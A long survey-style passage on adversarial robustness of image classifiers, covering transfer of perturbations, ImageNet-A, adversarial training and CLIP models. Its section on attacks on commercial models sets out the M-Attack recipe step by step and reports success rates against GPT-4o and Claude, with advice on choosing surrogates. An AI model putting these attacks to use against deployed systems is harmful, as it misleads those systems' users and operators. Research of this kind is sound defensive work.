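People who add noise to their photographs to protect them from image generators keep the change small so that friends still see a normal picture. The change doesn't need to be secret, as long as it doesn't spoil the photograph.

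## Whether the images also fool other models

An image that gets past a human reviewer is useless to an attacker unless it also fools the classifier. Attackers who cannot read the classifier's weights, as is often the case, can choose or craft the image against a surrogate model and rely on transfer, meaning that the image fools the target too. Transfer also matters to defenders, because it determines whether photographs that fooled one network help predict the errors of the network they use.

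### Measuring transfer

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, crafted perturbations on a source model and tested the resulting images on a target model. They measured untargeted attacks by the share of images the target misclassified, and targeted attacks by the share for which the target ranked the attacker's chosen label among its top five.

The untargeted share overstates transfer, because the target model also misclassifies unperturbed images. MobileNet-0.25-128, the least accurate of the 18 classifiers, gets 58.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures wrong. A perturbation with no effect would therefore seem to transfer to it more than half the time on random pictures.

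One remedy is to test only on images that the target classifies correctly without the perturbation. Su and colleagues left out pictures that the source misclassified, which removes some of the target's own errors but not all of them. Requiring every model to be right would discard about two thirds of the pictures, since all 18 classifiers agreed on the correct label for only 327 of the 1,000, and those are presumably the easiest. Another remedy is to report the target's accuracy on the same pictures before and after the perturbation.

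Neither remedy works directly for natural adversarial examples, because nobody altered the photographs and so there is no earlier version to compare them with. The baseline has to come from comparable unfiltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, on which classifiers usually score at least 90%. The photographs they downloaded were probably harder than these even before filtering. Both ResNet-50s failed on every crop of at least 11% of the dragonfly photographs, so their ordinary error rate on that pool was probably above 11%. The ImageNet baseline therefore slightly exaggerates how well the images transfer, but the error rates on the finished set are so high that the correction hardly matters.

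### ImageNet-A and models outside its filter

Hendrycks and colleagues tested ImageNet-A on many networks that had played no part in choosing the photographs.

| Model | Design | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, trained again from scratch | Convolutional, same design as the filter | 2.17% |
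| ResNet-152 | Convolutional, deeper version of the filter | 6.05% |
| DeiT-small | Transformer | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | Transformer | 28.2% |

DenseNet-121 got about 98% of these photographs wrong, although it classifies most ordinary pictures of the same classes correctly, so it and ResNet-50 fail on largely the same images.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining a ResNet-50 on Places365, a collection of labelled scenes, made little difference. They tried it because earlier work had suggested that scene classifiers learn different features, but after further training on ImageNet the model scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 trained on 80% of ImageNet-A still got less than 2% of the remaining photographs right. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures in some 21,000 classes, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to 11.41%.

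Filtration does not guarantee this much transfer. In language tests built this way, the errors of BERT, a 2018 language model, did not reliably carry over even to the weaker GPT-1. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that they kept only the hardest examples, whereas the language datasets drop only the easiest.

The photographs also fooled DeiT, a transformer with no convolutional layers, though less often. Part of the difference may come from DeiT's training, which includes Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. Mixup alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points.

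### The knee

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes for about 200 models. The plot bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Models that are less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary pictures score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on the ordinary pictures goes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

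A simple model produces the same shape. Suppose that photographs can be ranked by difficulty, and that each classifier gets everything right up to its own limit and everything wrong beyond it. Let r be the share of photographs that the filter model gets wrong and s the share that another model gets wrong. The filtered set contains only the share r. Then:

- If s ≥ r, the other model fails on the whole filtered set and scores 0%.
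- If s < r, it scores (r − s)/r, so each point of ordinary accuracy is worth 1/r points on the filtered set.

With r = 10%, each point of improvement becomes 10 points on the filtered set, which is consistent with the slope Taori and colleagues found. The agreement is only approximate because real networks do not follow a single ranking exactly and ImageNet-A also went through manual selection. But the model shows why a small improvement in a classifier can look like a large gain in robustness on a filtered set.

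The knee is at ResNet-50 because Hendrycks and colleagues used that model as their filter, and a different filter model would have moved the knee. A near-zero score for a weaker network therefore shows mainly that it shares ResNet-50's errors and adds others of its own. The score barely helps to compare it with other weak networks.

Taori and colleagues contrast this with ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating ImageNet's original collection process without filtering out easy pictures. Models lose less accuracy on it at first, but later models have closed the gap slowly. A model as accurate as EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on an extra 300 million images, was expected to lose 8.6 points, and EfficientNet-L2 still lost 7.5.

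They conclude that filtering against a model does not necessarily produce a harder test in the long run, and cite SWAG, a filtered language test of commonsense inference. When SWAG appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

The knee suggests that an attacker should choose a surrogate at least as accurate as the target. Photographs that fool a strong classifier will probably fool a weaker one, even if their designs differ, but those that fool a weak classifier may be easy for a stronger one.

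### Perturbations within and across families

In early experiments with computed perturbations, the design of the surrogate mattered more. Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of source and target among classifiers from seven families, each a group of networks with the same basic design but different sizes. One set of tests used an iterative attack similar to PGD with an l_∞ budget of 0.3, or about 76/255. That is 19 times RobustBench's ImageNet budget, so the changes would have been obvious.

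Even with this budget, most images transferred well only within a family. Untargeted transfer was close to 100% among DenseNets of different depths, among ResNets and among VGG networks, but it could be much lower between families. Images crafted on VGG-16 and VGG-19 were exceptions and fooled other families far more often. Su and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, which the other designs build on. Images crafted on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but those crafted on Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG-16.

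A more thorough attack on the source model often transferred worse. The one-step fast gradient sign method transferred best, and the iterative attack transferred better with fewer steps. Attacks that search for the smallest change transferred worst. Extra steps probably adapt the perturbation to details of the source model that other networks do not share. Targeted attacks transferred much less often than untargeted ones, because the other model has to make a particular mistake.

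Hendrycks and colleagues cited this study to argue that natural adversarial examples are the more general threat, because their photographs had fooled every model family they tested. The contrast was reasonable for attacks that closely follow the gradient of one surrogate model. It has weakened because attackers have learned to avoid relying on the peculiarities of a single network.

### Attacks on commercial models

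One way to make a perturbation fool other models is to craft it against several surrogate models at once, so that it has to exploit something they share. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents that read pictures, compares surrogates for an attack on GPT-4o. A perturbation crafted on one open model succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Using both raised the rate to 41%, but adding two more models brought it only to 45%. The paper calls these rounded figures descriptive, so the size of the jump is more informative than the exact rates.

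Another change is to attack the model's internal features instead of its final label. This suits multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in free text and have no fixed list of classes. Many of them use an image encoder such as CLIP. The attacker can alter one picture so that its embedding, its position in the encoder's space, moves towards another picture's, and hope that the commercial model's encoder treats the result similarly.

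Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, combined both ideas in an attack called M-Attack:

1. Choose a source picture and a target picture that the model should describe instead.
2. Crop a random region covering at least half of the source picture and enlarge it to full size.
3. Compute how similar its embedding is to that of the target picture, or of a crop of it, and average the result over three CLIP models.
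4. Move each pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the similarity, and cut off any change larger than the budget.
5. Repeat with a new crop.

The cropping is the main innovation. Li, Zhao and colleagues had noticed that failed perturbations looked like nearly uniform noise, and that models sometimes responded with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models. Random cropping makes each region carry recognisable detail from the target picture, which other models are more likely to detect.

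Researchers judge success here by whether the model's text describes the target picture, not by whether a label is wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues used two automatic scores, one of which counts matching keywords. The baseline error rate matters less than in untargeted tests, because a model would rarely describe a clean photograph of a pizza as elephants.

M-Attack's success depended heavily on the budget and on the model:

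| l_∞ budget | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 29% |

Li, Zhao and colleagues also report more than 90% success on GPT-4.5 and o1. Their main tests used 100 pictures, so the rates are uncertain by several percentage points. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, the attack mostly failed on GPT-4o and almost always failed on Claude. The high success rates came from larger budgets, at which people can often see the change when they compare the picture with the original.

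*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.20% on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% on Claude 4.7. The higher rate on the newer version suggests that model updates do not reliably stop such attacks.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) match features both in the embedding of the whole picture and in groups of small patches within it. They give less weight to patches with no good counterpart in the target picture, and vary the brightness and colour balance during the search so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact rendering. They report that the attack consistently beat earlier transfer attacks on both open-source and commercial models.

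One altered picture can also fool several companies' products. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described a perturbed picture of a pizza in terms of elephants and their natural environment. In another, they described a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they show that this can happen, but not how often. The pictures were uploaded through the companies' ordinary browser interfaces, so the perturbations survived whatever processing those interfaces apply.

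Attacks still transfer better within a model family, though the relevant family may now be that of the image encoder. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, an attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, a close relative, and 45% and 39% on SigLIP and InternViT, which are less closely related. Even the lowest of these rates is too high for a defender to ignore. Companies do not disclose which encoders their commercial models use, so an attacker cannot know in advance how similar the surrogate is to the target.

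### Adversarially trained surrogates

An attacker can also choose an adversarially trained surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs this way and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer tests, they used four small designs as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in both versions. They crafted untargeted perturbations at 16/255 for 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using an attack that averages the gradient over progressively brighter copies of each image. They kept pictures that the targets already misclassified, so the clean accuracies are needed to interpret the results. The table gives averages for each combination.

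| Surrogate | Target | Target's clean accuracy | Accuracy on transferred images | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarial training protected the targets fairly well against perturbations from standard surrogates, but perturbations from other adversarially trained networks removed four fifths of the targets' accuracy. A defender who tested only with standard surrogates would badly overestimate the target's resistance.

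Adversarially trained surrogates have a smaller advantage against standard targets, and in three of the four pairs where a standard target belonged to the surrogate's own family, the standard surrogate did more damage. For example, perturbations from a standard DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy from 74.80% to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for perturbations from the adversarially trained version. An attacker who knows the target's family may do better with a standard surrogate from that family, but one who doesn't should probably use an adversarially trained surrogate.

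Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to the features the networks use. They computed which pixels contributed most to the prediction for a picture of an ostrich. In the adversarially trained DenseNet-121, these were on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the shape of an ostrich should also affect other networks that rely on shape. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few example pictures.

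The defence was also fairly weak because the networks trained on perturbations of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack budget. Stronger adversarial training might change the size of the effect.

### A fixed set and a repeatable procedure

Models have become much better at classifying ImageNet-A over time. *DINOv3* (2025) reports scores of 85.4% for a version of the DINOv3 model and 84.3% for SigLIP 2, both of which classified pictures by matching them to text descriptions. Very large and varied training collections probably help because they show objects in many more settings than ImageNet does. Both scores are close to the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people, but a good classifier would still make fewer errors on ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes.

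The photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified are therefore a poor source of attacks on a current model. An attacker could still use the pictures that SigLIP 2 gets wrong, about 16% of the set or nearly 1,200, but would have to identify them.

A norm-bounded attack is a procedure, so the attacker can run it again when a new model appears. With access to the weights, this takes no more skill than before, and PGD reduced an undefended CLIP to 0.00% accuracy on ImageNet. Without the weights, the attacker needs suitable surrogate models, but the results on Claude and GPT models show that researchers have kept finding them. A high score on ImageNet-A does not mean a model is safe from these attacks. SigLIP 2 is the successor to SigLIP, and perturbations crafted for CLIP fooled a SigLIP encoder 45% of the time.

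This comparison is slightly unfair because it compares a fixed set of images with an attack procedure. A saved set of perturbed images can also become less effective against newer models. In tests by Awad and colleagues, perturbations crafted on a standard DenseNet-121 reduced ResNet-152's accuracy to 17.30%, but reduced the accuracy of the newer and more accurate EfficientNetV2-L only to 46.85%. An attacker can also repeat the search for natural adversarial examples with a current model as the filter. If classifiers' errors overlap as much as the knee suggests, the new set would also fool most weaker models.

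However, each new search is harder than the last. If the filter model fails on 2% of photographs instead of 10%, the attacker has to download five times as many to get the same number of failures. A larger share of those failures are also labelling mistakes, so they need more checking by hand. If 1% of uploads carry the wrong label, as in the earlier example, wrong labels make up about 9% of the filtered pictures at a 10% failure rate, a third at 2%, and half at 1%.

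Automation only partly reduces this work. The video tests by Shankar and colleagues repeat the search for each classifier without new labelling, but they lowered accuracy far less than computed perturbations do, because a video contains only the few variations that happened to occur during filming. Editing the images can produce more variations, but the results are no longer unmodified photographs.

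Repeating the search for each model also changes what the result measures. Models' scores are comparable on ImageNet-A, where the pictures stay the same, but not on sets filtered by different models. A search for natural adversarial examples that treated every model equally would run each one on the same large, carefully labelled pool and report the share of pictures it gets wrong, which is its ordinary error rate on that pool.

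## What adversarial training does for natural hard images

Adversarial training, the main defence against norm-bounded perturbations, trains a network on images that are perturbed throughout training to be especially hard for it. On most sets of real photographs, the resulting network does worse than the same network trained normally, even though training on hard images might be expected to help with photographs that are hard for other reasons.

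### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed every image:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y; w) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem, and the defender solves the rest. In practice, researchers approximate the maximum with a short run of PGD. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, trained ImageNet classifiers this way with a budget of 4/255 and three PGD steps per image. One training step works as follows:

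1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and hold the network's current weights fixed.
2. Perturb each photograph with PGD. Each of the three steps moves a pixel value by two thirds of the budget, so together they can carry it from one end of the allowed range to the other.
3. Run the perturbed photographs through the network and compute the loss against the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.
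5. Discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

The perturbations exploit the weights as they were in step 2, so the attack has to start afresh after every update.

Adversarial training with three attack steps per weight update needs four forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more compute.

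Adversarial training also usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), ResNet-50 fell from 76.3% to 57.8% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the transformer ViT-B/16 fell from 66.6% to 60.1%. ResNet-50 lost less when Liu and colleagues trained it, dropping 9.8 points, and the deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 dropped 6.9 and 5.8 points. Adversarial training left ResNet-50 with 34.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, a budget at which undefended classifiers score close to zero.

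### The direct test on ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues compared several ways of training a ResNet-50 by their accuracy on ImageNet-A.

| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet training | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| Style transfer, which replaces textures with those of artworks | 2.30% |
| AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture | 3.8% |
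| Cutout, which hides random regions | 4.4% |
| Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another | 7.3% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |

Adversarial training was the only method in the table that did worse than ordinary training, but the gap was 0.49 points, or about 37 of the 7,500 photographs. Random guessing among 200 classes would get about that many right. If each score varied like an independent random sample, the gap would be a little over two standard errors. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty, and other researchers have reported scores for ordinary ResNet-50s from 0.1% to 3.1%, a range far wider than the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also took the adversarially trained network from another group, so its training probably differed from the baseline's in other ways.

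The test could not have detected much harm, because accuracy was only 2.17% without adversarial training. ResNet-50 was the filter model, and less accurate networks score close to chance on ImageNet-A, so a drop in clean accuracy alone could produce a score like 1.68%. The result is better evidence that adversarial training does not help much. CutMix classified about 385 more photographs correctly on the same test, so a benefit of that size would have been easy to see.

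### Effective and relative robustness

Comparing accuracy on hard photographs alone confuses robustness with general accuracy, because a generally better classifier will usually do better on hard photographs too. Taori and colleagues separate the two with two measures. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on a standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on a distribution-shifted set.

Effective robustness is accuracy on the shifted set beyond what the model's standard accuracy predicts:

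ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The function β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with a given standard accuracy typically reach on the shifted set. Taori and colleagues estimated it by rescaling both axes and fitting a line to these models' results. The fit was nearly perfect for ImageNetV2, which repeated ImageNet's collection process, with an r² of 1.00.

Relative robustness is the change that an intervention such as adversarial training makes to a particular model's accuracy on the shifted set:

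τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is the original model and f′ is the version with the intervention.

In an example from the paper, model A scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% on the shifted set, and those with 90% score 80%. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = +7 points, and model B's is 76 − 80 = −4. If A is the result of applying adversarial training to B, the relative robustness is 75 − 76 = −1 point. A is more robust than its standard accuracy suggests, but B is still the better choice for classifying the shifted photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore consider an intervention useful only if both measures are positive.

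### The study of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary networks, 86 with an intervention meant to improve robustness (such as adversarial training or special data augmentation), and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise, simulated fog and PGD attacks. Others used only unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, video frames and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

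Taori and colleagues first checked whether resistance to perturbations predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Excluding ordinary models, the correlation was −0.05, or practically no linear relationship. The correlation for resistance to synthetic corruptions was slightly higher, at 0.24. The correlation is low partly because hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The largest value they report among the more accurate models is 2.1 points. The main finding is therefore that models had become much more resistant to PGD without becoming noticeably better on new photographs than their clean accuracy implied. They reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts.

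Adversarial training came closest to helping on video. Taori and colleagues used the video frames from Shankar and colleagues' study, measuring standard accuracy on the anchor frames and shifted accuracy on the worst neighbouring frames.

| Video dataset | Average effective robustness | Average relative robustness (ResNet-50 models) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
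| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |

An adversarially trained network loses less accuracy between the anchor frame and the worst neighbouring frame than an ordinary network with the same anchor accuracy. This makes sense because small differences between frames resemble small perturbations more than a new scene does. But adversarially trained networks have much lower anchor accuracy, so an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more of the worst frames correctly on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

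More training data was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and its effect was small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had slightly negative effective robustness, at −0.23 points. More of the same data did not seem to matter. When Taori and colleagues trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same.

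### Ordinary and adversarially trained versions of one network

ImageNet-A is more informative for networks that score well above the floor. ARES-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, covers 55 models and includes ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 11 networks, all trained by the procedure described above. The table gives the ordinary version's accuracy first and the adversarially trained version's second.

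| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 66.1% | 0.1% → 2.6% | 17.9% → 9.1% | 35.4% → 40.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% → 70.4% | 5.1% → 3.7% | 19.1% → 11.8% | 38.7% → 42.9% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 81.5% → 70.1% | 16.3% → 3.4% | 22.9% → 11.0% | 44.2% → 42.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% → 78.1% | 41.3% → 14.1% | 27.1% → 17.7% | 53.5% → 59.4% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% → 73.4% | 11.4% → 8.9% | 13.2% → 12.7% | 32.8% → 50.7% |
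| Swin-B | 83.4% → 76.8% | 35.8% → 13.1% | 25.5% → 15.5% | 46.6% → 53.5% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A for 10 of the 11 networks. The exception was ResNet-50, whose accuracy rose from 0.1% to 2.6%. The ordinary ResNet-50 probably scored so low because it is the same network, or nearly the same, that Hendrycks and colleagues used to filter the dataset's images. They got 2.17% after training a ResNet-50 from scratch, so 2.6% is hardly an improvement.

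Adversarial training greatly reduced the stronger networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A. ConvNeXt-L classified about 3,100 of the photographs correctly without it and about 1,060 with it. All 11 networks also did worse with adversarial training on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-V, which shows three-dimensional objects from viewpoints chosen by an attack method. These results are more convincing than the comparison at 2%, but Liu and colleagues obtained most of the ordinary networks already trained, so some of each difference may come from other training choices.

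Relative robustness is therefore clearly negative on these sets. Measuring effective robustness requires a comparison with ordinary networks of the same clean accuracy, and the benchmark contains some close matches.

| Network | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.1% | 14.1% | 17.7% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 78.2% | 6.4% | 20.0% | 40.5% |
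| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.8% | 13.1% | 15.5% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-101 | Ordinary | 77.3% | 5.1% | 19.1% | 38.7% |

At equal clean accuracy, the adversarially trained networks look better on ImageNet-A than ordinary ones. This may be due to their newer designs and the data augmentation in their training, since an ordinary ViT-B reached 11.4% on ImageNet-A with a clean accuracy of 75.8%. Most of the damage on ImageNet-A seems to come from the loss of clean accuracy. Above the knee, each point of clean accuracy goes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so a 6.2-point drop in clean accuracy would be enough to explain ConvNeXt-L's fall.

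The results on ObjectNet are less favourable. The adversarially trained networks score 2.3 and 3.6 points below ordinary networks with about the same clean accuracy, so their ObjectNet accuracy seems slightly lower than their clean accuracy predicts.

### Where adversarial training helped

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. Ten of the 11 networks in ARES-Bench did better on it after adversarial training, even though they did worse on ordinary photographs. ViT-B gained nearly 18 points.

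Taori and colleagues had found the same effect. Among the models trained without extra data, the one with the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R (+22.7 points) was trained on PGD perturbations and had extra layers that remove noise from its internal features. Its relative robustness was also positive (+5.7 points), so it met both of their conditions. Some models trained on more data reached an effective robustness of +29.1 points.

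This benefit does not extend to hard photographs in general. ARES-Bench includes a ResNet-152 with the same kind of noise-removing layers, trained on perturbations of up to 16/255. It scored higher than an ordinary ResNet-152 on ImageNet-R (43.5% against 40.5%) but lower on ImageNet-A (3.4% against 6.4%) and ObjectNet (8.0% against 20.0%).

Tang and colleagues report a small gain on ImageNet-A from "half" adversarial training, which mixes clean and perturbed images. They tried it with two training recipes for ViT-B/16.

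| Recipe | Version | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Ordinary | 66.7% | 3.87% |
| Plain | Half adversarial | 70.0% | 5.04% |
| Strong | Ordinary | 75.1% | 6.47% |
| Strong | Half adversarial | 74.7% | 6.57% |

With the plain recipe, the perturbed images improved accuracy on both sets, including for an MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolutions nor attention. With the strong recipe, which was designed for vision transformers, the gain on ImageNet-A shrank to about eight photographs. The strong recipe without perturbations also beat the plain recipe with them. The two comparisons are not equivalent, because the perturbation budget was 0.5/255 for the strong recipe and 16/255 for the plain one. Still, the most likely explanation is that the perturbed images served as additional training data for a network that had not learned enough from the plain recipe. Liu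 and colleagues offer a similar explanation for ViT, the only design in their benchmark whose average score across all ten test sets rose after adversarial training.

### Perturbations as data augmentation

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used perturbed images as extra training data to raise accuracy on clean images rather than to resist attacks. They started from the idea that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because clean and perturbed images have different statistics.

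The mismatch matters most in batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal features using the mean and variance of the current batch. If half the batch is clean and half perturbed, the layer computes averages that fit neither. Xie and colleagues' method, AdvProp, therefore gives the network two sets of these layers:

1. Take a batch of clean images and compute perturbations for them with PGD, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
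2. Run the clean images through the main normalisation layers and the perturbed ones through the auxiliary layers. Both sets of images share all the network's other weights.
3. Add the two losses, L(x, y) + max L(x + δ, y), and update the weights.
4. After training, delete the auxiliary layers and classify every test image with the main ones.

Standard adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues formulated it, uses only the second term of this sum. AdvProp also uses small budgets, from 1/255 to 4/255, matched to the size of the network.

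AdvProp raised ImageNet-A accuracy for every EfficientNet tested, from the small B0 to the large B7. The gains depended strongly on size:

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, AdvProp | ImageNet-A, ordinary | ImageNet-A, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 29.4% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 37.7% | 44.7% |

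These are gains in relative robustness, but they are weaker evidence of effective robustness because clean accuracy also rose. For B5 and B7, ImageNet-A accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points for each point of clean accuracy, about the rate Taori and colleagues found among models in general. The comparison is rough because their rate is based on clean accuracy on the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, while the table gives clean accuracy on all 1,000.

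Part of the gain came from mixing clean and perturbed images. An EfficientNet-B7 trained on the mixture with a single set of normalisation layers reached 40.4% on ImageNet-A, and the separate layers added another 4.3 points. The mixture alone lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points for every ResNet Xie and colleagues tried, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. Training an EfficientNet-B3 only on perturbed images reduced its clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%, and training on clean images for the last epochs recovered most of the loss.

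AdvProp did better on ImageNet-R than its clean accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues measured its accuracy at 57.8%, the highest of any model trained without extra data, and its effective robustness at +7.5 points.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since each update takes about seven forward and backward passes with five PGD steps. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reduces this overhead while trying to keep the benefits. Pyramid adversarial training applies a similar idea to vision transformers, with perturbations at several scales, from coarse patterns down to single pixels. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) describes a version that is up to 70% faster than the original, with a similar gain in clean accuracy. It also aims to improve accuracy on images unlike the training data.

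Researchers sometimes use "adversarial" even more loosely. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on images with random noise or blur, without computing any perturbation against the network. Training on blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but barely changed accuracy on noisy or unaltered ones.

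### CLIP models and web-scale training

The best CLIP models do far better on ImageNet-A than any network in ARES-Bench, so adversarial training could lower their accuracy there by much more than it could lower ResNet-50's.

Wang and colleagues compared two methods that make an existing CLIP model resistant to perturbations by briefly fine-tuning it on perturbed ImageNet images. TeCoA trains the model to match each perturbed image to the text for its class. FARE uses the image encoder's features and needs no labels. They also trained their own model, ΔCLIP, on perturbed images from the start, using DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. The budgets in the table are those used in training.

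| Model | Adversarial training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | None | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| FARE | Fine-tuning, 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 85.5% |
| FARE | Fine-tuning, 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 80.2% |
| TeCoA | Fine-tuning, 2/255 | 80.1% | 32.5% | 47.6% | 80.1% |
| TeCoA | Fine-tuning, 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 74.4% |
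| OpenCLIP L/14 | None | 72.8% | 46.5% | 59.9% | 84.9% |
| ΔCLIP H/14 | Pretraining, 4/255 then 8/255 | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 91.3% |

Fine-tuning lowered the OpenAI model's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 30 to 51 points. Lower clean accuracy could explain the drop for ConvNeXt-L, but it cannot here, because TeCoA at 2/255 raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.6 points while accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by more than half. All four fine-tuned models also did worse than the original on ImageNet-R.

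Wang and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to ImageNet, which is much less varied than CLIP's original training data. Without a CLIP model fine-tuned on unperturbed ImageNet images for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the narrow data and how much from the perturbations. The perturbation budget does matter, since doubling it from 2/255 to 4/255 with the same method and data lowered ImageNet-A accuracy by another 12.7 points with TeCoA and 16.9 with FARE.

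ΔCLIP's results suggest that adversarial training on varied data does much less damage. ΔCLIP scored about as well on ImageNet-A as OpenCLIP, an undefended model trained on 400 million web images, and better than every fine-tuned model. But ΔCLIP is a larger network than OpenCLIP, trained on more data and with larger input images. A version of OpenAI's CLIP that takes 336-pixel images scored 77.5% on ImageNet-A, compared with 70.8% for the 224-pixel version, so input size alone can matter a lot. An undefended network of ΔCLIP's size, trained on the same data, might therefore score well above 46.1%, but the comparison does not include one. Recent undefended models such as SigLIP 2 score about 84%.

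Wang and colleagues also attacked the models on ImageNet-A, using two versions of PGD with 100 steps each and a budget of 4/255. ΔCLIP's accuracy fell to 21.6%, less than half its unattacked score, whereas on ordinary ImageNet pictures it fell only from 74.8% to 60.0%. The fine-tuned models fell to 3.0% or less on ImageNet-A. So even a well-defended model is much easier to fool when the attacker can start from a hard photograph.

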